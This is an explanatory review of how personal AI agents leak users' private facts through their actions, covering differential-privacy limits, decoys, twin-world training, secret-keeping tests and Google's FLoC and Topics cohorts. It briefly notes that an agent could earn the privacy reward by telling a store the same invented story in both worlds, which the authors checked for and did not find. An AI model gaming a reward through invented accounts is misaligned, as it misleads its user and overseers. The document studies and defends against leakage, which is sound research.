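The argument starts from the fact that a large network contains very few good recommendations for any one person. An accurate system has to favour these heavily, so it gives some poor candidate a tiny probability. But adding t links would make that candidate the best one, and an accurate system would then have to give it a high probability. Under the privacy guarantee, each added link can multiply the candidate's probability by at most e^ε, so t links can multiply it by at most e^(εt). If t and ε are both small, the probability can't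 rise far enough unless it starts higher, which means the system can't favour the good candidates enough to be accurate.

In the paper's example, the network has 400 million members, about 100 of them are good recommendations, and 150 links must change to alter the best candidate (t = 150). At ε = 0.1, no method can guarantee more than 46% of the best achievable benefit. At ε = 0.2, the same formula sets almost no limit. But if changing ten links is enough to alter the best candidate, the limit is less than 2% even at ε = 1.

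Many people in real networks have few links. Machanavajjhala and colleagues tested recommendations based on shared contacts in a sample of nearly 100,000 Twitter accounts. At ε = 1, a standard private method achieved less than 1% of the possible benefit for 98% of users, and the bound means no private method could exceed 3% for 95% of them. In a smaller, denser network of Wikipedia voters, the private method achieved less than 60% of the possible benefit for 60% of users. People with the fewest links got the worst recommendations, although they probably needed good ones most.

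### Fresh noise wears off

If an agent draws new noise for every action, an observer can average it out. This is partly why Li and colleagues' attacker repeats its first request to see whether a choice recurs. In the formal accounting, the ε values of separate actions add up. If a café customer wants a total ε of 1 over 250 lunches, each lunch can use only 0.004. The assistant will then order the preferred lunch 50.1% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A more careful calculation that accepts a δ of one in 100,000 raises this to only about 50.3%.

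*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) tests adding random noise to the offers of an agent that bargains over a price. In the paper's example, Alice will pay up to $3,000 for health insurance, and her agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps suggest a limit near $3,000, even if the agent never states it. The method adds fresh noise to each offer, with more in the early rounds and less near the end.

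In 3,000 simulated negotiations, attackers estimated the buyer's limit closely enough in 82 to 83% of cases without noise and 33 to 40% with it. Always guessing the middle of the range would succeed about 10% of the time. With noise, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and negotiations took about 1.4 times as long. The final price rose from 89.0% to 90.8% of the buyer's limit. Rani counts this as a slight gain, although a buyer like Alice would pay more.

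The formal guarantee in this test was very weak. By Rani's formula, the last round alone has an ε of 20, which allows the odds to change by a factor of almost 500 million. The proof also assumes that the agent caps its offers at a public figure, but in the experiments it capped them at the buyer's secret limit. The real evidence of protection is therefore the drop in the attackers' accuracy, though most of the attackers had trained only on negotiations without noise. One that adapted to the noise was slightly more accurate, at 34.1% compared with 32.5%. None of them could combine several negotiations by the same buyer, which Rani acknowledges might defeat the method.

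### Fixed noise always fails the same people

The assistant could instead add noise only once per customer, by recording each new customer's preference wrongly with probability 0.3 and acting on that record every day. Unless the café has other evidence, its confidence then stays at 70%, as it did when the records contained accidental errors.

With fixed noise, the assistant is still right 70% of the time on average, but the same three customers in ten get the wrong lunch every day. Fresh noise spreads the mistakes out, so that every customer gets the wrong lunch on about three days in ten. With 1,000 possible preferences and an ε of 1, fixed noise would make the assistant permanently record the wrong preference for 997 customers in 1,000.

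Users who always get the wrong lunch will complain. If the assistant then corrects its record, the café sees their orders change permanently and can work out their true preferences. It can also infer the preferences of customers whose orders never change, because they evidently had nothing to complain about. Fixed noise keeps working only if the assistant ignores its user's corrections, which few people would accept.

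Drawing new noise once a month would be a compromise, but each draw gives the café another piece of evidence. After eleven draws, the café could again guess the preference correctly 92% of the time. The assistant would also have to use the same draw with every café, because two cafés that compared separate draws would learn more than either could alone.

### Decoy actions

An agent can also hide a true action among false ones. The user still gets what they wanted, but the agent has to do extra work. Suppose an agent searches a medical site for its user's condition, one of 1,000 equally likely ones, and adds nine random decoy searches. The site can narrow the condition to ten candidates, so it still learns 6.6 of the roughly 10 bits of information about the condition. This isn't differentially private for any ε, because the site can rule out every condition the agent didn't search for.

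Choosing new decoys for each visit exposes the user's condition even faster than adding new noise each time. If the agent picks a new set of nine decoys for its next visit, there is a 92% chance that the user's real condition is the only one to appear both times. Using the same nine decoys every time prevents this. The site then never has more than a one-in-ten chance of identifying the condition, and the user is never badly served, but the agent has to run ten searches per visit instead of one.

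That calculation holds only if the decoys are as plausible as the truth. A site operator who knows a visitor is 25 can discount a search about dementia care as a probable decoy. In Jeong and colleagues' test, decoy questions weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

Decoys suit searches better than purchases or bookings. A dinner ordered as a decoy is wasted, and booking four tables and cancelling three costs the restaurants money. An observer may also mistake a decoy for a real action. An insurer that saw a decoy search about heart disease might treat the user as a heart patient.

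### Whether the standard is too strict

Zheng and colleagues argue that ordinary differential privacy contradicts the purpose of personalised prediction, because it requires nearly the same output for any two users. This is true at small values of ε, but a less strict privacy measure would not keep the preference secret either. Under the mutual-information bound, an agent that is right 90% of the time with 1,000 equally likely preferences must reveal through its actions at least 8.5 of the roughly 10 bits needed to identify the preference.

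The standard can be too strict for a private fact behind the preference. In the hotel example, all ten guests with diabetes need a fridge, as do 20 of the other 90. Suppose the assistant must hide the diagnosis with ε = 1 and, among the guests without diabetes, requests fridges for only the 20 who need them. It can then request one for a guest with diabetes at most e times as often as for a guest without, or 60% of the time, so four of the ten would have nowhere to keep their insulin. To guarantee all ten a fridge, the assistant would have to request one for every guest, whatever the value of ε.

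A narrower guarantee can avoid this by comparing fewer pairs of users. He and colleagues compare only users who have the same task but different private details. Under this guarantee, the assistant needs no randomness to request a fridge for everyone who needs one, as long as it never gives the reason. Rani's guarantee compares only budgets within a set distance of each other, so a seller may learn roughly what a buyer can afford but should find it harder to learn the exact limit.

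Under the narrower guarantee, a plain request for a fridge still raises the hotel's suspicion of diabetes by more than ordinary differential privacy with a small ε would allow. A guest who finds that unacceptable has to give up the fridge, bring a cool box, or stay at a hotel with a fridge in every room.

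## Training agents to act the same whatever the private fact

To meet a guarantee that compares only users with the same task, an agent doesn't need noise, but it must act the same for two customers who want the same gloves, whatever else is happening in their lives. Shahriar and colleagues found that telling an agent to keep secrets often fails. In the simulated shop of He and colleagues, a privacy instruction reduced the share of episodes in which the small model Llama-3.1-8B mentioned sensitive details from 50.8% to 9.4%, but the merchant's distinguishing advantage fell only from 0.914 to 0.469.

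Checking for mentions of private details can miss leaks because agents replace those details with vaguer phrases. One customer wanted a jar opener and had also written about a husband's affair and a sister's cancer. The agent, Qwen3-8B, told the store's assistant about "family issues, health concerns, and emotional stress". A model that checked for mentions of the private details put the chance of a leak at 0.5%. Another model, which had to choose whether the agent was acting for this customer or an invented one, favoured the right customer by about 100 to one.

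Many methods of training agents for privacy penalise only what such a check would detect. In October 2026, He and colleagues proposed penalising what an observer could infer.

### Two versions of the same customer

Their method, twin-world training, starts from a shopping request that contains a lot of personal background. A language model then rewrites it as a message from an invented customer who wants exactly the same product but has a different life. In the request for gardening gloves, the collapsed pension fund becomes a small side business, and a daughter's opioid addiction becomes chronic migraines. About half of the replacements are harmless, and the rest are sensitive in some other way. The method replaces details instead of deleting them because a shorter message might make the agent act differently for reasons unrelated to the private facts.

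The agent does the task in both worlds, and the simulator records the merchant's view: the agent's messages, its searches, the products it opened and its basket. A second model, the distinguisher, reads a view together with both customers' private details and estimates which customer is the real one. This gives a score for the evidence in the view:

ℓ = ln [Pr(view | true world) / Pr(view | twin world)]

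A score of 0 means the view fits both customers equally well, and a score of 3 means it fits the true one about 20 times better. The order of the customers might bias the distinguisher, so He and colleagues average over both orders. They also subtract the score for an empty view, because the distinguisher might rate one customer as more likely even without evidence.

The reward for one attempt is

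reward = task success − λ · Σ min(max(ℓ, 0), κ)

Task success runs from 0 to 1, and the sum covers every observer who should not learn the private facts. The weight λ sets how much privacy counts, and κ caps the penalty. In the shop, λ was 0.5 and κ was 3, so a very revealing attempt lost 1.5 points, more than the 1 point it could earn by succeeding. The penalty can't fall below zero, so the agent gains nothing by pointing the merchant to the wrong customer.

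The agent tries each task four times in each of the two worlds. Training then makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above the average of all eight.

Before training, the agent told the store's assistant that one buyer of gloves was retired with financial difficulties and that the other had chronic migraines. The distinguisher's scores were both above 9, or odds of more than 10,000 to one. After training, the agent asked for "a simple, cheap pair of work gloves" for both buyers and bought the same product. The scores were −1.12 and 1.00, so the distinguisher slightly favoured the same buyer both times and was right once.

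### Why one score can cover every observer

If the score were exact, its average over the two worlds would be

J = ½ [KL(P₀‖P₁) + KL(P₁‖P₀)]

where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of views in the two worlds and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between them is at most √(J/2). No observer can therefore identify the true world with a probability above

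½ (1 + √(J/2))

If training reduced J to 0.02, even an observer far more capable than the distinguisher would be right at most 55% of the time.

This limit assumes the exact ratio, but a real distinguisher only estimates it. The cap also weakens the link between the penalty and J when views are very revealing. The proof therefore explains why the reward should work, but it doesn't certify any particular trained agent. Tests with other observers can't certify one either, because a better observer might find something those observers missed.

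The score must also cover everything the observer sees. If the penalty covered only searches, an agent could open one irrelevant product page for the first customer and a different one for the second. Its searches, success and reward would be the same as if it had always opened the same page, yet the merchant could tell the customers apart with certainty. He and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the unscored part of the view allows two such harmless-looking actions. Scoring the whole view avoids this problem, because nothing computed from the view can reveal more than the view itself.

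In the earlier *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) used a method called PA-DR to train research agents to avoid web searches that together reveal a company's private information. Leakage fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, while accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. The observer in those tests saw only the searches. In He and colleagues' shop, where the messages leaked the information, penalising the searches left the merchant's advantage at 0.863.

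### Results for shopping

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 200 generated tasks and tested it on 128 others, with customers not seen in training. In the harder version of the shop, the search function never shows a suitable product. The store's assistant recommends one only after the agent names at least half the requirements, so the agent can't protect its user by refusing to talk.

They also tested three defences that need no training, including a privacy instruction and rewriting the input to remove unnecessary details. The rewriting idea came from *AirGapAgent* (2024), which reported scores of about 90% for both privacy and usefulness in its own tests.

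The third was PrivacyChecker, which Li and colleagues also tested. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Privacy in Action* to make the agent first list each flow of information, including its sender, recipient and subject. In their own tests, GPT-4o disclosed sensitive items in 8% of cases with PrivacyChecker and 33% with an ordinary privacy instruction. Qwen3-8B did so in 24% and 40% of cases, respectively.

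The table gives results for the harder shop and for a separate test in which the agent writes a message. The advantages shown are those achieved by Qwen3-32B, a larger model that was not used to train the agents.

| Method | Shopping tasks completed | Merchant's advantage | Helpfulness of messages (0 to 3) | Recipient's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58.6% | 0.809 | 2.75 | 0.591 |
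| Privacy instruction | 62.3% | 0.789 | 2.79 | 0.556 |
| Rewriting the input | 35.2% | 0.012 | 2.77 | 0.542 |
| PrivacyChecker | 38.1% | 0.266 | 2.66 | 0.507 |
| Training for task success only | 87.7% | 0.910 | 2.77 | 0.549 |
| PA-DR | 91.2% | 0.863 | 2.69 | 0.264 |
| Twin-world training | 83.8% | 0.031 | 2.60 | 0.194 |

Twin-world training made the agent both more private and more successful, but the privacy penalty did not cause the extra success. Training for success alone raised success slightly further, to 87.7%, and made the agent leak more. Gurung and colleagues likewise found that rewarding research agents only for their results increased leakage. Hiding the private facts lowered success by about four percentage points compared with the agent trained for success alone, and by about seven compared with PA-DR.

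Rewriting the input protected users slightly better, but both it and PrivacyChecker made the agent fail more often. The small model may be part of the problem, since Wang and colleagues found that larger models generally leaked less. However, they also examined 36 leaks that the larger model DeepSeek-R1 made while using PrivacyChecker. The model had judged the disclosure acceptable in 18 cases, and in another 11 it had correctly judged the disclosure inappropriate but made it anyway.

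Other observers also learned little from the twin-trained agent's behaviour. He and colleagues trained one observer on each agent's own views, and it reached an advantage of 0.863 against the original agent but only 0.002 against the twin-trained agent. Over eight sessions, Qwen3-32B's advantage rose from 0.045 to 0.094, so it was still right only 55% of the time. If its advantage had grown in proportion to the square root of the number of sessions, it would have reached 0.127.

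An agent could also earn this reward by telling the store the same invented story in both worlds. He and colleagues used a model to check for this and found no invented circumstances. In 98.4% of episodes, all the messages were about what the customer wanted to buy.

### Results for messages

Twin-world training worked less well on messages. In these tasks, the agent reads a record of earlier work that includes something sensitive about a person, then writes to someone who shouldn't learn it. Training reduced the recipient's chance of telling the two worlds apart from 80% to 60% (guessing would give 50%). It also slightly reduced helpfulness. PA-DR did nearly as well, because the message is all the recipient sees.

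Penalising leakage more heavily didn't reduce it. When He and colleagues raised the weight λ from 0.1 to 0.15, helpfulness fell from 2.60 to 2.37 but the advantage stayed near 0.20. In these tasks the private item is the subject of the message, so it may be hard to write a useful message that reveals nothing about it.

### Which parts of the method mattered

He and colleagues also trained agents without parts of the method. After 60 training steps in the harder shop, the merchant's advantage was 0.922 when the penalty covered only searches, 0.785 without the corrections to the distinguisher's score, and 0.508 when a model penalised mentions of private details instead of what an observer could infer.

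That last comparison depends on when training stops. After 120 steps, the penalty on mentions had reduced the advantage to 0.023, and the agent completed 95.1% of tasks. Twin-world training of the same length gave an advantage of 0.062, with 88.3% of tasks completed. In this shop, the simpler penalty took longer but ended up at least as good.

Matched twins weren't essential in the shop either. Comparing each customer with one from an unrelated task gave an advantage of 0.008, because the private details had nothing to do with the product. For messages, where the private item and the task are closely connected, the unrelated comparison left an advantage of 0.332, rather than the 0.194 left by matched twins.

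He and colleagues also tried the twin idea without any training. The agent drafts four possible actions and prefers one it would have been about as likely to take in the other world. This reduced the advantage from 0.591 to 0.420 for messages, but only from 0.809 to 0.746 in the shop, where every draft reply to the store's assistant contained the private fact.

### Withholding only when there is something to hide

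An agent that keeps quiet only for users with something to hide reveals who those users are. The hotel assistant explained every fridge request except those for insulin, so an unexplained request revealed that the guest needed insulin.

Language models can give away a secret by trying too hard to avoid it in their writing. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and asked for a short story. A reader model then saw two stories and had to pick the one that went with a given word. When the instructions were simply not to reveal the word, the reader was right up to 79% of the time. When the instructions were to avoid everything associated with the word, the reader usually picked the wrong story, because the right one was so far from the word. Choosing the story the reader rejected would have been right 75% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 91% for GPT-5.4.

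When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was avoiding a secret word, it set about two thirds of its stories in a lighthouse, except when the word was "lighthouse". Anyone familiar with its other stories could have guessed the word from the missing lighthouse. Short jokes leaked nothing, mostly because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret. These tests used single words in fiction, which is very different from an agent's email to a hotel.

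Database researchers met the same problem with systems that refuse some questions to protect private data. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an example with three secret numbers. The system reveals that they add up to 15, then refuses to give the largest. It refuses only when an answer would expose one of the numbers, which here happens only if all three are 5, so the refusal reveals all three. The solution is to base refusals only on the questions and earlier answers, which the person asking already knows. An assistant could likewise refuse every unnecessary question about health, without first checking whether its user is ill.

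Users with nothing to hide may not want such a rule. Suppose a landlord asks every applicant's assistant about rent arrears, and the assistants can prove the answer at no cost. Applicants without arrears will want their assistants to say so. The landlord then assumes that anyone silent owes something, so those who owe a little are better off disclosing it, and so on until only those who owe the most stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), unravelling can stop early if disclosure is costly, or if the silent party might not know the answer. An assistant with access to its user's bank records can't easily claim not to know.

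The legal scholar Scott Peppet has warned of a "full disclosure future" in which people who keep secrets seem to have something to hide, according to a review in Jotwell. Assistants that each do the best for their own user could create this future. Training one assistant to stay silent for everyone won't prevent it if most other assistants disclose whatever helps their users.

### When wanting privacy is revealing

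How much someone values privacy can also be a clue to the private fact. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (2010) studies how to buy data from people who each set a price on their loss of privacy, and notes that these prices may be private too. In *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (2011), Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky point out that the auctions don't protect the prices, although people may well ask for more when they have something to hide. Their designs protect both a person's data and the value that person places on privacy.

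In one example, a publisher asks readers to name their favourite magazine and gives each reader a copy of the one they name. The publisher announces a winner, with enough randomness to make the result ε-differentially private. A reader who names the wrong magazine loses at least g, because they get one they like less, and avoids a privacy loss of at most v·ε, where v is how much they value privacy. Honesty is the best choice for anyone whose v is below g/ε. The publisher can't satisfy people who value privacy without limit, so it ignores the answers of readers whose v is above a threshold. The randomness also makes it hard to tell from the result whether any given reader was above the threshold.

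This works because each reader barely affects the published result, but a shop sees every assistant's messages separately. Suppose 10% of users have diabetes, and an assistant offers a setting that hides health information. If 60% of users with diabetes switch it on but only 10% of the others do, a shop that detects the setting can infer a 40% chance that the user has diabetes. The setting is safe only if everybody has it on or if observers can't detect it.

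A shop can interpret silence only if it knows how the assistant normally behaves. Nissim and colleagues give the related example of a man asked whether he wants rye or wholewheat bread. If half of people prefer each, nobody can tell from a single answer whether he was honest or tossed a coin. But a shop that deals with thousands of copies of the same assistant will soon learn its habits.

### The leakage that training leaves in place

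He and colleagues' results suggest that shopping agents could disclose much less than they do now, with success rates a few percentage points lower. But the tests were narrow. In the simulated store, agents faced one scripted question about the customer's circumstances and no follow-ups, whereas Li and colleagues' attacker learned most by choosing its next request. The message test replayed fixed records. He and colleagues trained only one small model, once with each method, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

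Customers could also lose more in a real shop. In the simulation, a purchase succeeds if the product meets the listed requirements, so customers lose nothing when the agent leaves out everything else about them. A real sales assistant might use some of those details to suggest a better product.

Most importantly, the shop tests covered almost only avoidable leakage. Twin-world training keeps the context the task needs the same in both worlds, so it never penalises what that context reveals. It could teach the hotel assistant not to mention insulin, but a plain request for a fridge would still hint at diabetes.

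## Personalising to groups instead of individuals

A plain request for a fridge partly hides which guests have diabetes, because it puts those ten guests in the same group as 20 others. An assistant can apply this idea more widely by sorting its users into groups, or cohorts, and treating everyone in a cohort the same way. It still adapts to what people want, but less precisely.

Suppose a million users fall into 500 cohorts of 2,000, and the assistant knows nothing about a user except the cohort label. By the data processing inequality, its actions can't carry more information about the user than the label does, which is about 9 bits (log₂500). Singling out one person in a million takes about 20 bits, so an observer who works out the label still has 2,000 candidates. Observing more of the assistant's actions doesn't narrow the list, as long as the label stays the same.

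This limit fails if anything else about the user affects what the assistant does, such as a delivery address or a stored memory. It is also an average, so the label of a small cohort can exceed it. The label of a cohort with only 50 members reveals more than 14 bits about each of them. Designers therefore usually set a minimum cohort size, k, which makes each label k-anonymous, meaning that at least k people share it.

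### What a shared setting gets wrong

Suppose an assistant sets the temperature of hotel rooms. Guests' preferred temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and a guest's discomfort grows with the square of the difference between the room's temperature and the one they prefer. If every room has the same setting, the best choice is 20°C.

If the guests are split at the mean, those in the warmer half prefer 21.6°C on average, which is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations above the mean. Giving each half its own average temperature removes about 64% of the squared error, because the share removed is the square of that distance, 2/π. Using four groups, with boundaries near 18, 20 and 22°C, removes about 88%.

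| Groups | Settings (°C) | Squared error removed | Error for a guest who likes 26°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0% | 6.0°C |
| 2 | 18.4, 21.6 | 64% | 4.4°C |
| 4 | 17.0, 19.1, 20.9, 23.0 | 88% | 3.0°C |
| 8 | 15.7, 17.3, 18.5, 19.5, 20.5, 21.5, 22.7, 24.3 | 97% | 1.7°C |

For a single taste, a label of 1 or 2 bits provides most of the benefit of full personalisation, but guests don't benefit equally. With four groups, the guest who likes 26°C is still 3°C too cold, because the settings that minimise the average error are close to what most guests prefer.

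Splitting guests into two groups also leaves about 31% of them worse off than a single setting would, including some with ordinary preferences. The single setting perfectly suits someone who likes exactly 20°C, but with two groups their room is 1.6°C too warm or too cold.

### Many tastes and few groups

Grouping becomes much less efficient when people differ in many unrelated ways. Suppose guests have 20 independent tastes of equal importance, each following a bell curve. Splitting every taste at its mean would take 2²⁰ groups, more than a million, so a hotel chain with a million guests would have less than one guest per group on average.

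With 500 cohorts, the assistant could divide users by eight of the tastes and use one setting for each of the other twelve. This removes only about 25% of the total squared error. Better groupings can remove more, but the rate-distortion limit is 46%. With 100 independent tastes, 500 cohorts can remove at most 12%.

Real tastes are often correlated, which makes grouping work better. In the extreme case where a single trait determines all 20 tastes, two groups again remove 64% of the error. How well grouping works therefore depends more on how many preferences vary independently than on how many preferences people have.

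### Google's interest cohorts

The largest trial of cohorts was in web advertising. Advertising companies have long relied on third-party cookies, small files that let a company recognise the same browser on every site where it has content. Google planned to remove these cookies from Chrome, and in 2020 proposed a replacement, Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), which would tell advertisers only which cohort a user belonged to.

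The Chromium Projects' *FLoC Origin Trial & Clustering* describes how the version that Google tested in 2021 formed cohorts. The browser turned the name of each site the user had visited in the past week into a fixed list of pseudorandom numbers. It added the lists together and recorded only whether each total was positive or negative, which produced a string of 50 bits. People who visited similar sites tended to get similar strings. A Google server then divided users by the first bit, the second bit and so on, as long as each resulting group had at least 2,000 users.

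The result was 33,872 cohorts, so a label could carry up to 15 bits. This is far more than in the example with 500 cohorts, but Chrome also had far more users.

To check the cohorts' sizes, the server had to count the strings of individual users who synchronised their browsing data with Google. Each browser could then work out its own label locally. Advertisers saw only the cohorts, but Google needed data about individuals to create them. Despite its name, the tested version did not use federated learning, which trains a shared model while the raw data stay on people's devices.

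Ravichandran (2020), a Google engineer, reported that grouping people by interests improved recall by 350% and precision by 70% over random groups of users. The group labels therefore carried useful information, but random groups are a weak comparison, and the result doesn't measure how much advertisers would lose by targeting groups instead of individuals.

### When the cohort is the secret

A large cohort can hide a member's identity and still reveal private facts about them. If all 2,000 members have looked up the same rare illness, the label reveals that interest for every member. In the hotel example, a third of the guests who ask for a fridge have diabetes. The assistant could lower that share to a fifth by adding 20 other guests to the group, but they would get fridges they don't need.

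Google blocked sensitive cohorts. The browser returned no label if a cohort's members visited sites in sensitive categories, such as medicine or religion, at a rate more than ten percentage points above that of users in general. This removed 792 cohorts, or 2.3%.

A fixed threshold of ten percentage points can miss large differences in rare categories. If 1% of all users visit a certain kind of site, a cohort in which 10% do so would pass the test, although its members are ten times as likely as the average user to visit such sites. A stricter threshold would block more cohorts and leave more people without personalisation. Mozilla's *Privacy analysis of FLoC* judged Google's safeguards insufficient.

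The categories also covered websites, not their visitors. In *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web*, Berke and Calacci (2022) applied Google's test to race and household income, using a year of browsing data from more than 90,000 devices in the United States. Racial and income groups differed significantly in which sites they visited, but FLoC's cohorts were no more likely than random ones to concentrate people of one race or income band. This result is reassuring about race and income, but it doesn't establish the same for illness or religion.

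### When a changing label becomes a name

A more serious problem was that FLoC labels changed as people's browsing changed. A site could record a visitor's label each week, and if two sites recorded the same unusual sequence of labels, they could conclude that they had the same visitor. Removing third-party cookies was meant to prevent this.

Berke and Calacci measured how often sequences of weekly cohort labels were unique in 305,312 four-week samples of browsing. With a minimum cohort size of 2,000, the samples formed about 100 cohorts each week. A hundred labels allow a million different sequences over three weeks and a hundred million over four. More than half of the sequences were unique after three weeks, and more than 95% after four, even though every label was k-anonymous in its own week.

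Adding more users makes this worse. If the minimum cohort size stays at 2,000, a larger population produces more cohorts and so more possible sequences. The 33,872 cohorts in Google's trial allowed more than a billion sequences over two weeks.

Keeping each person's label fixed would stop the sequence from growing, but the assistant would keep serving people according to their old tastes. To follow changing tastes, it has to send new information, and a minimum cohort size doesn't limit how much that information reveals in total.

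### Topics

In 2022 Google replaced FLoC with Topics. Beugin and McDaniel (2025), in *Technical Report*, describe a later version of Topics. Each week the browser sorted the sites a user visited into 469 topics and kept the user's top five. A company that placed adverts on a site could ask for up to three topics, one for each of the past three weeks. The browser picked each one at random from that week's five, except that 5% of the time it picked from the whole list. The browser normally returned a real topic only if the user had visited a site about that topic where the company was present.

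Topics improved on FLoC because the browser didn't need a central server to sort people into cohorts. Google also left sensitive subjects off its list of topics. Each site got a separate random draw, so two sites would often see different topics for the same person.

The random topics added little protection. A topic in the user's top five had a 19% chance of appearing in a given draw, while any other topic had about a one in 9,400 chance. That is a ratio of roughly 1,800, which corresponds to an ε of about 7.5 in differential privacy. For a very rare interest, a single appearance could still be a coincidence. A second appearance in another week would almost rule that out, since the browser was very unlikely to pick the same random topic twice.

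Jha, Leonardi and colleagues built an attack on this basis in *On the Robustness of Topics API to a Re-Identification Attack* (2023). Two sites each collect a user's topics over many weeks, discard those that appear too rarely, and look for matching profiles. In simulated groups of 1,000 users, the attack correctly identified up to 15–17% of people on the second site, and wrong matches stayed below 0.2%.

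Google's own researchers reported lower figures. In *Measuring Re-identification Risk*, Carey, Dick and colleagues (2023) tried to match people among 10 million users after eight overlapping weekly periods, and their best attack succeeded less than 3% of the time. Even a 1% success rate would be 100,000 times better than guessing. Nobody outside Google could check the result because the browsing data were private.

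*A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data* (Beugin and McDaniel, 2024) independently tested the API on public browsing records from 1,207 people in Germany. Two sites could match 2% of them after one observation, 3% after two and 4% after three. In any week, at least 93% had a set of top five topics unique in the sample, and almost half kept three or more of the five from one week to the next. The main protection was therefore that each site saw only one new topic a week.

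These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies covered different numbers of people and weeks. In all three, Topics identified far fewer people than third-party cookies, which are designed to recognise every browser that accepts them. But the risk of being identified rose as sites collected data for longer.

Advertisers also complained that common topics such as "News" were too general to be useful. Google responded by ranking topics first by their value to advertisers, then by how often the user visited sites on those topics. Beugin and McDaniel point out that this favours interests which fewer people share. The change probably made the labels more revealing as well as more useful to advertisers.

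### How the trial ended

Neither system replaced cookies. In mid-2024 Google decided to leave third-party cookies on by default, and on 17 October 2025 it announced that it would retire Topics and most of its other Privacy Sandbox tools. Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, cited the tools' low adoption and companies' feedback on their expected value. Google deprecated Topics in January 2026 and scheduled its removal from Chrome for July.

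For *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026), Grib, Verna and colleagues visited 10,000 popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026. In the last week, companies used the Topics API on about 17% of the sites where the researchers had accepted cookies. On about 70% of sites, outside companies still set cookies that could track a browser across sites. *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* (2026) covers seven years and also finds that adoption remained limited and uneven.

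The financial results were poor too. *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, by Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, reports an industry-wide experiment with more than 200 million advert views on over 5,000 publishers' sites. According to Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*, Privacy Sandbox recovered only about 4% of the revenue that publishers lost when cookies were removed.

This is weak evidence against adapting to groups. The figure covers the whole set of tools, not just Topics, and the researchers attribute it partly to low adoption and slow-loading adverts. Advertisers had little reason to switch while cookies still worked. The experiment also measured revenue, but what matters for a personal agent is how well it serves its user.

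### Mixing several people in one account

FLoC put each person in a single cohort, which works badly for people with many unrelated tastes. An assistant could instead group people separately for each taste. Twenty tastes with two groups each require 40 labels, whereas labelling every combination would require more than a million. However, each person's 20 labels must stay unlinked, because an observer who can link them can reconstruct the combination.

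*Privacy through Solidarity* (Biega, Saha Roy and Weikum, 2017) proposes a way to personalise to groups instead of individuals. A proxy between the users and a search engine or shop runs a set of mediator accounts. It splits each user's history across different accounts, each of which mixes several people. A user's questions about travel might go through one account and questions about parenting through another. Related questions still arrive together, so the search engine can personalise its answers without access to any one person's complete history.

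Biega and colleagues tested keeping each user's activity on a topic together in one account, scattering all activity across accounts at random, and several mixtures of the two. For search, they turned questions by 975 users of the Stack Exchange forums into 253,000 queries. For recommendations, they used music ratings by 1,719 Amazon customers.

| Test | Method | Distance from the closest account (higher is more private) | Change in results (lower is better) |
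|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Topics kept together | 0.320 | 0.170 |
| Search | Random | 0.863 | 0.266 |
| Recommendations | Topics kept together | 0.073 | 0.501 |
| Recommendations | Random | 0.262 | 0.690 |

The privacy score uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the mix of topics in a user's history with the mix in the most similar account. For search, the change in results is the disagreement between two rankings; for recommendations, it is the mean squared difference between predicted ratings. Without mediator accounts, all the scores would be zero.

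The recommendation error of 0.501, which Biega and colleagues describe as very low, means that predictions typically moved by about 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 5. A change of that size could easily alter what a shop recommends. The scores also compare the new results with those from each user's own account, not with what the user liked, so they measure how much the service changed but not how much worse it became.

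People with varied interests did best, because the proxy could separate their interests without breaking any of them up. People with a single strong interest gained little privacy when the proxy kept topics together, and lost more personalisation when it split them up. Biega and colleagues consider this limitation inherent, whatever the method of protection. For example, a user who asks only about one rare illness has no other interests to separate from it.

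The proxy sees who sends each request, so users must trust it to delete that link afterwards. Mediator accounts also work much better for searches than for deliveries, because a shop can sort an account's orders by address.

### Groups and mixtures in language models

Developers often adapt a language model with a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply. A shared reward model gives everyone the same scores. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, analyses a common personalised design in which all users share one set of features but weigh them differently:

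R(user, reply) = λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + … + λ_Jφ_J

The φs describe properties of the reply, such as its length or formality, and the λs are the user's weights. A developer can adapt to cohorts by giving every member of a cohort the same weights.

A cohort's weights can be slightly wrong for a user without changing which reply the model picks. Suppose the user's favourite reply always scores at least Δ higher than the runner-up, a condition that Kang also assumes. If the cohort's weights shift each reply's score by less than Δ/2, the favourite loses less than Δ/2 and any other reply gains less than Δ/2, so the model still picks the favourite. The user loses nothing by sharing the weights, and an observer learns at most which cohort the user is in.

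The number of cohorts needed for this guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose users' weights fill a ball of radius 1, and each user's weights must be no more than ¼ away from their cohort's weights. This takes at least 4², or 16, cohorts with two features and at least 4¹⁰, or more than a million, with ten. Fewer may be enough in practice if users' weights cluster together or if some features rarely affect the choice.

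A developer can also describe each user as a mixture of groups, such as 70% of one and 30% of another. This fits people better but gives up much of the privacy of a cohort. Assigning a user to one of four groups reveals at most 2 bits of information about them. Mixing the four groups in steps of 10% allows 286 possible mixtures, which can reveal up to 8.2 bits, and finer steps can reveal more. A mixture with precise percentages is effectively an individual profile.

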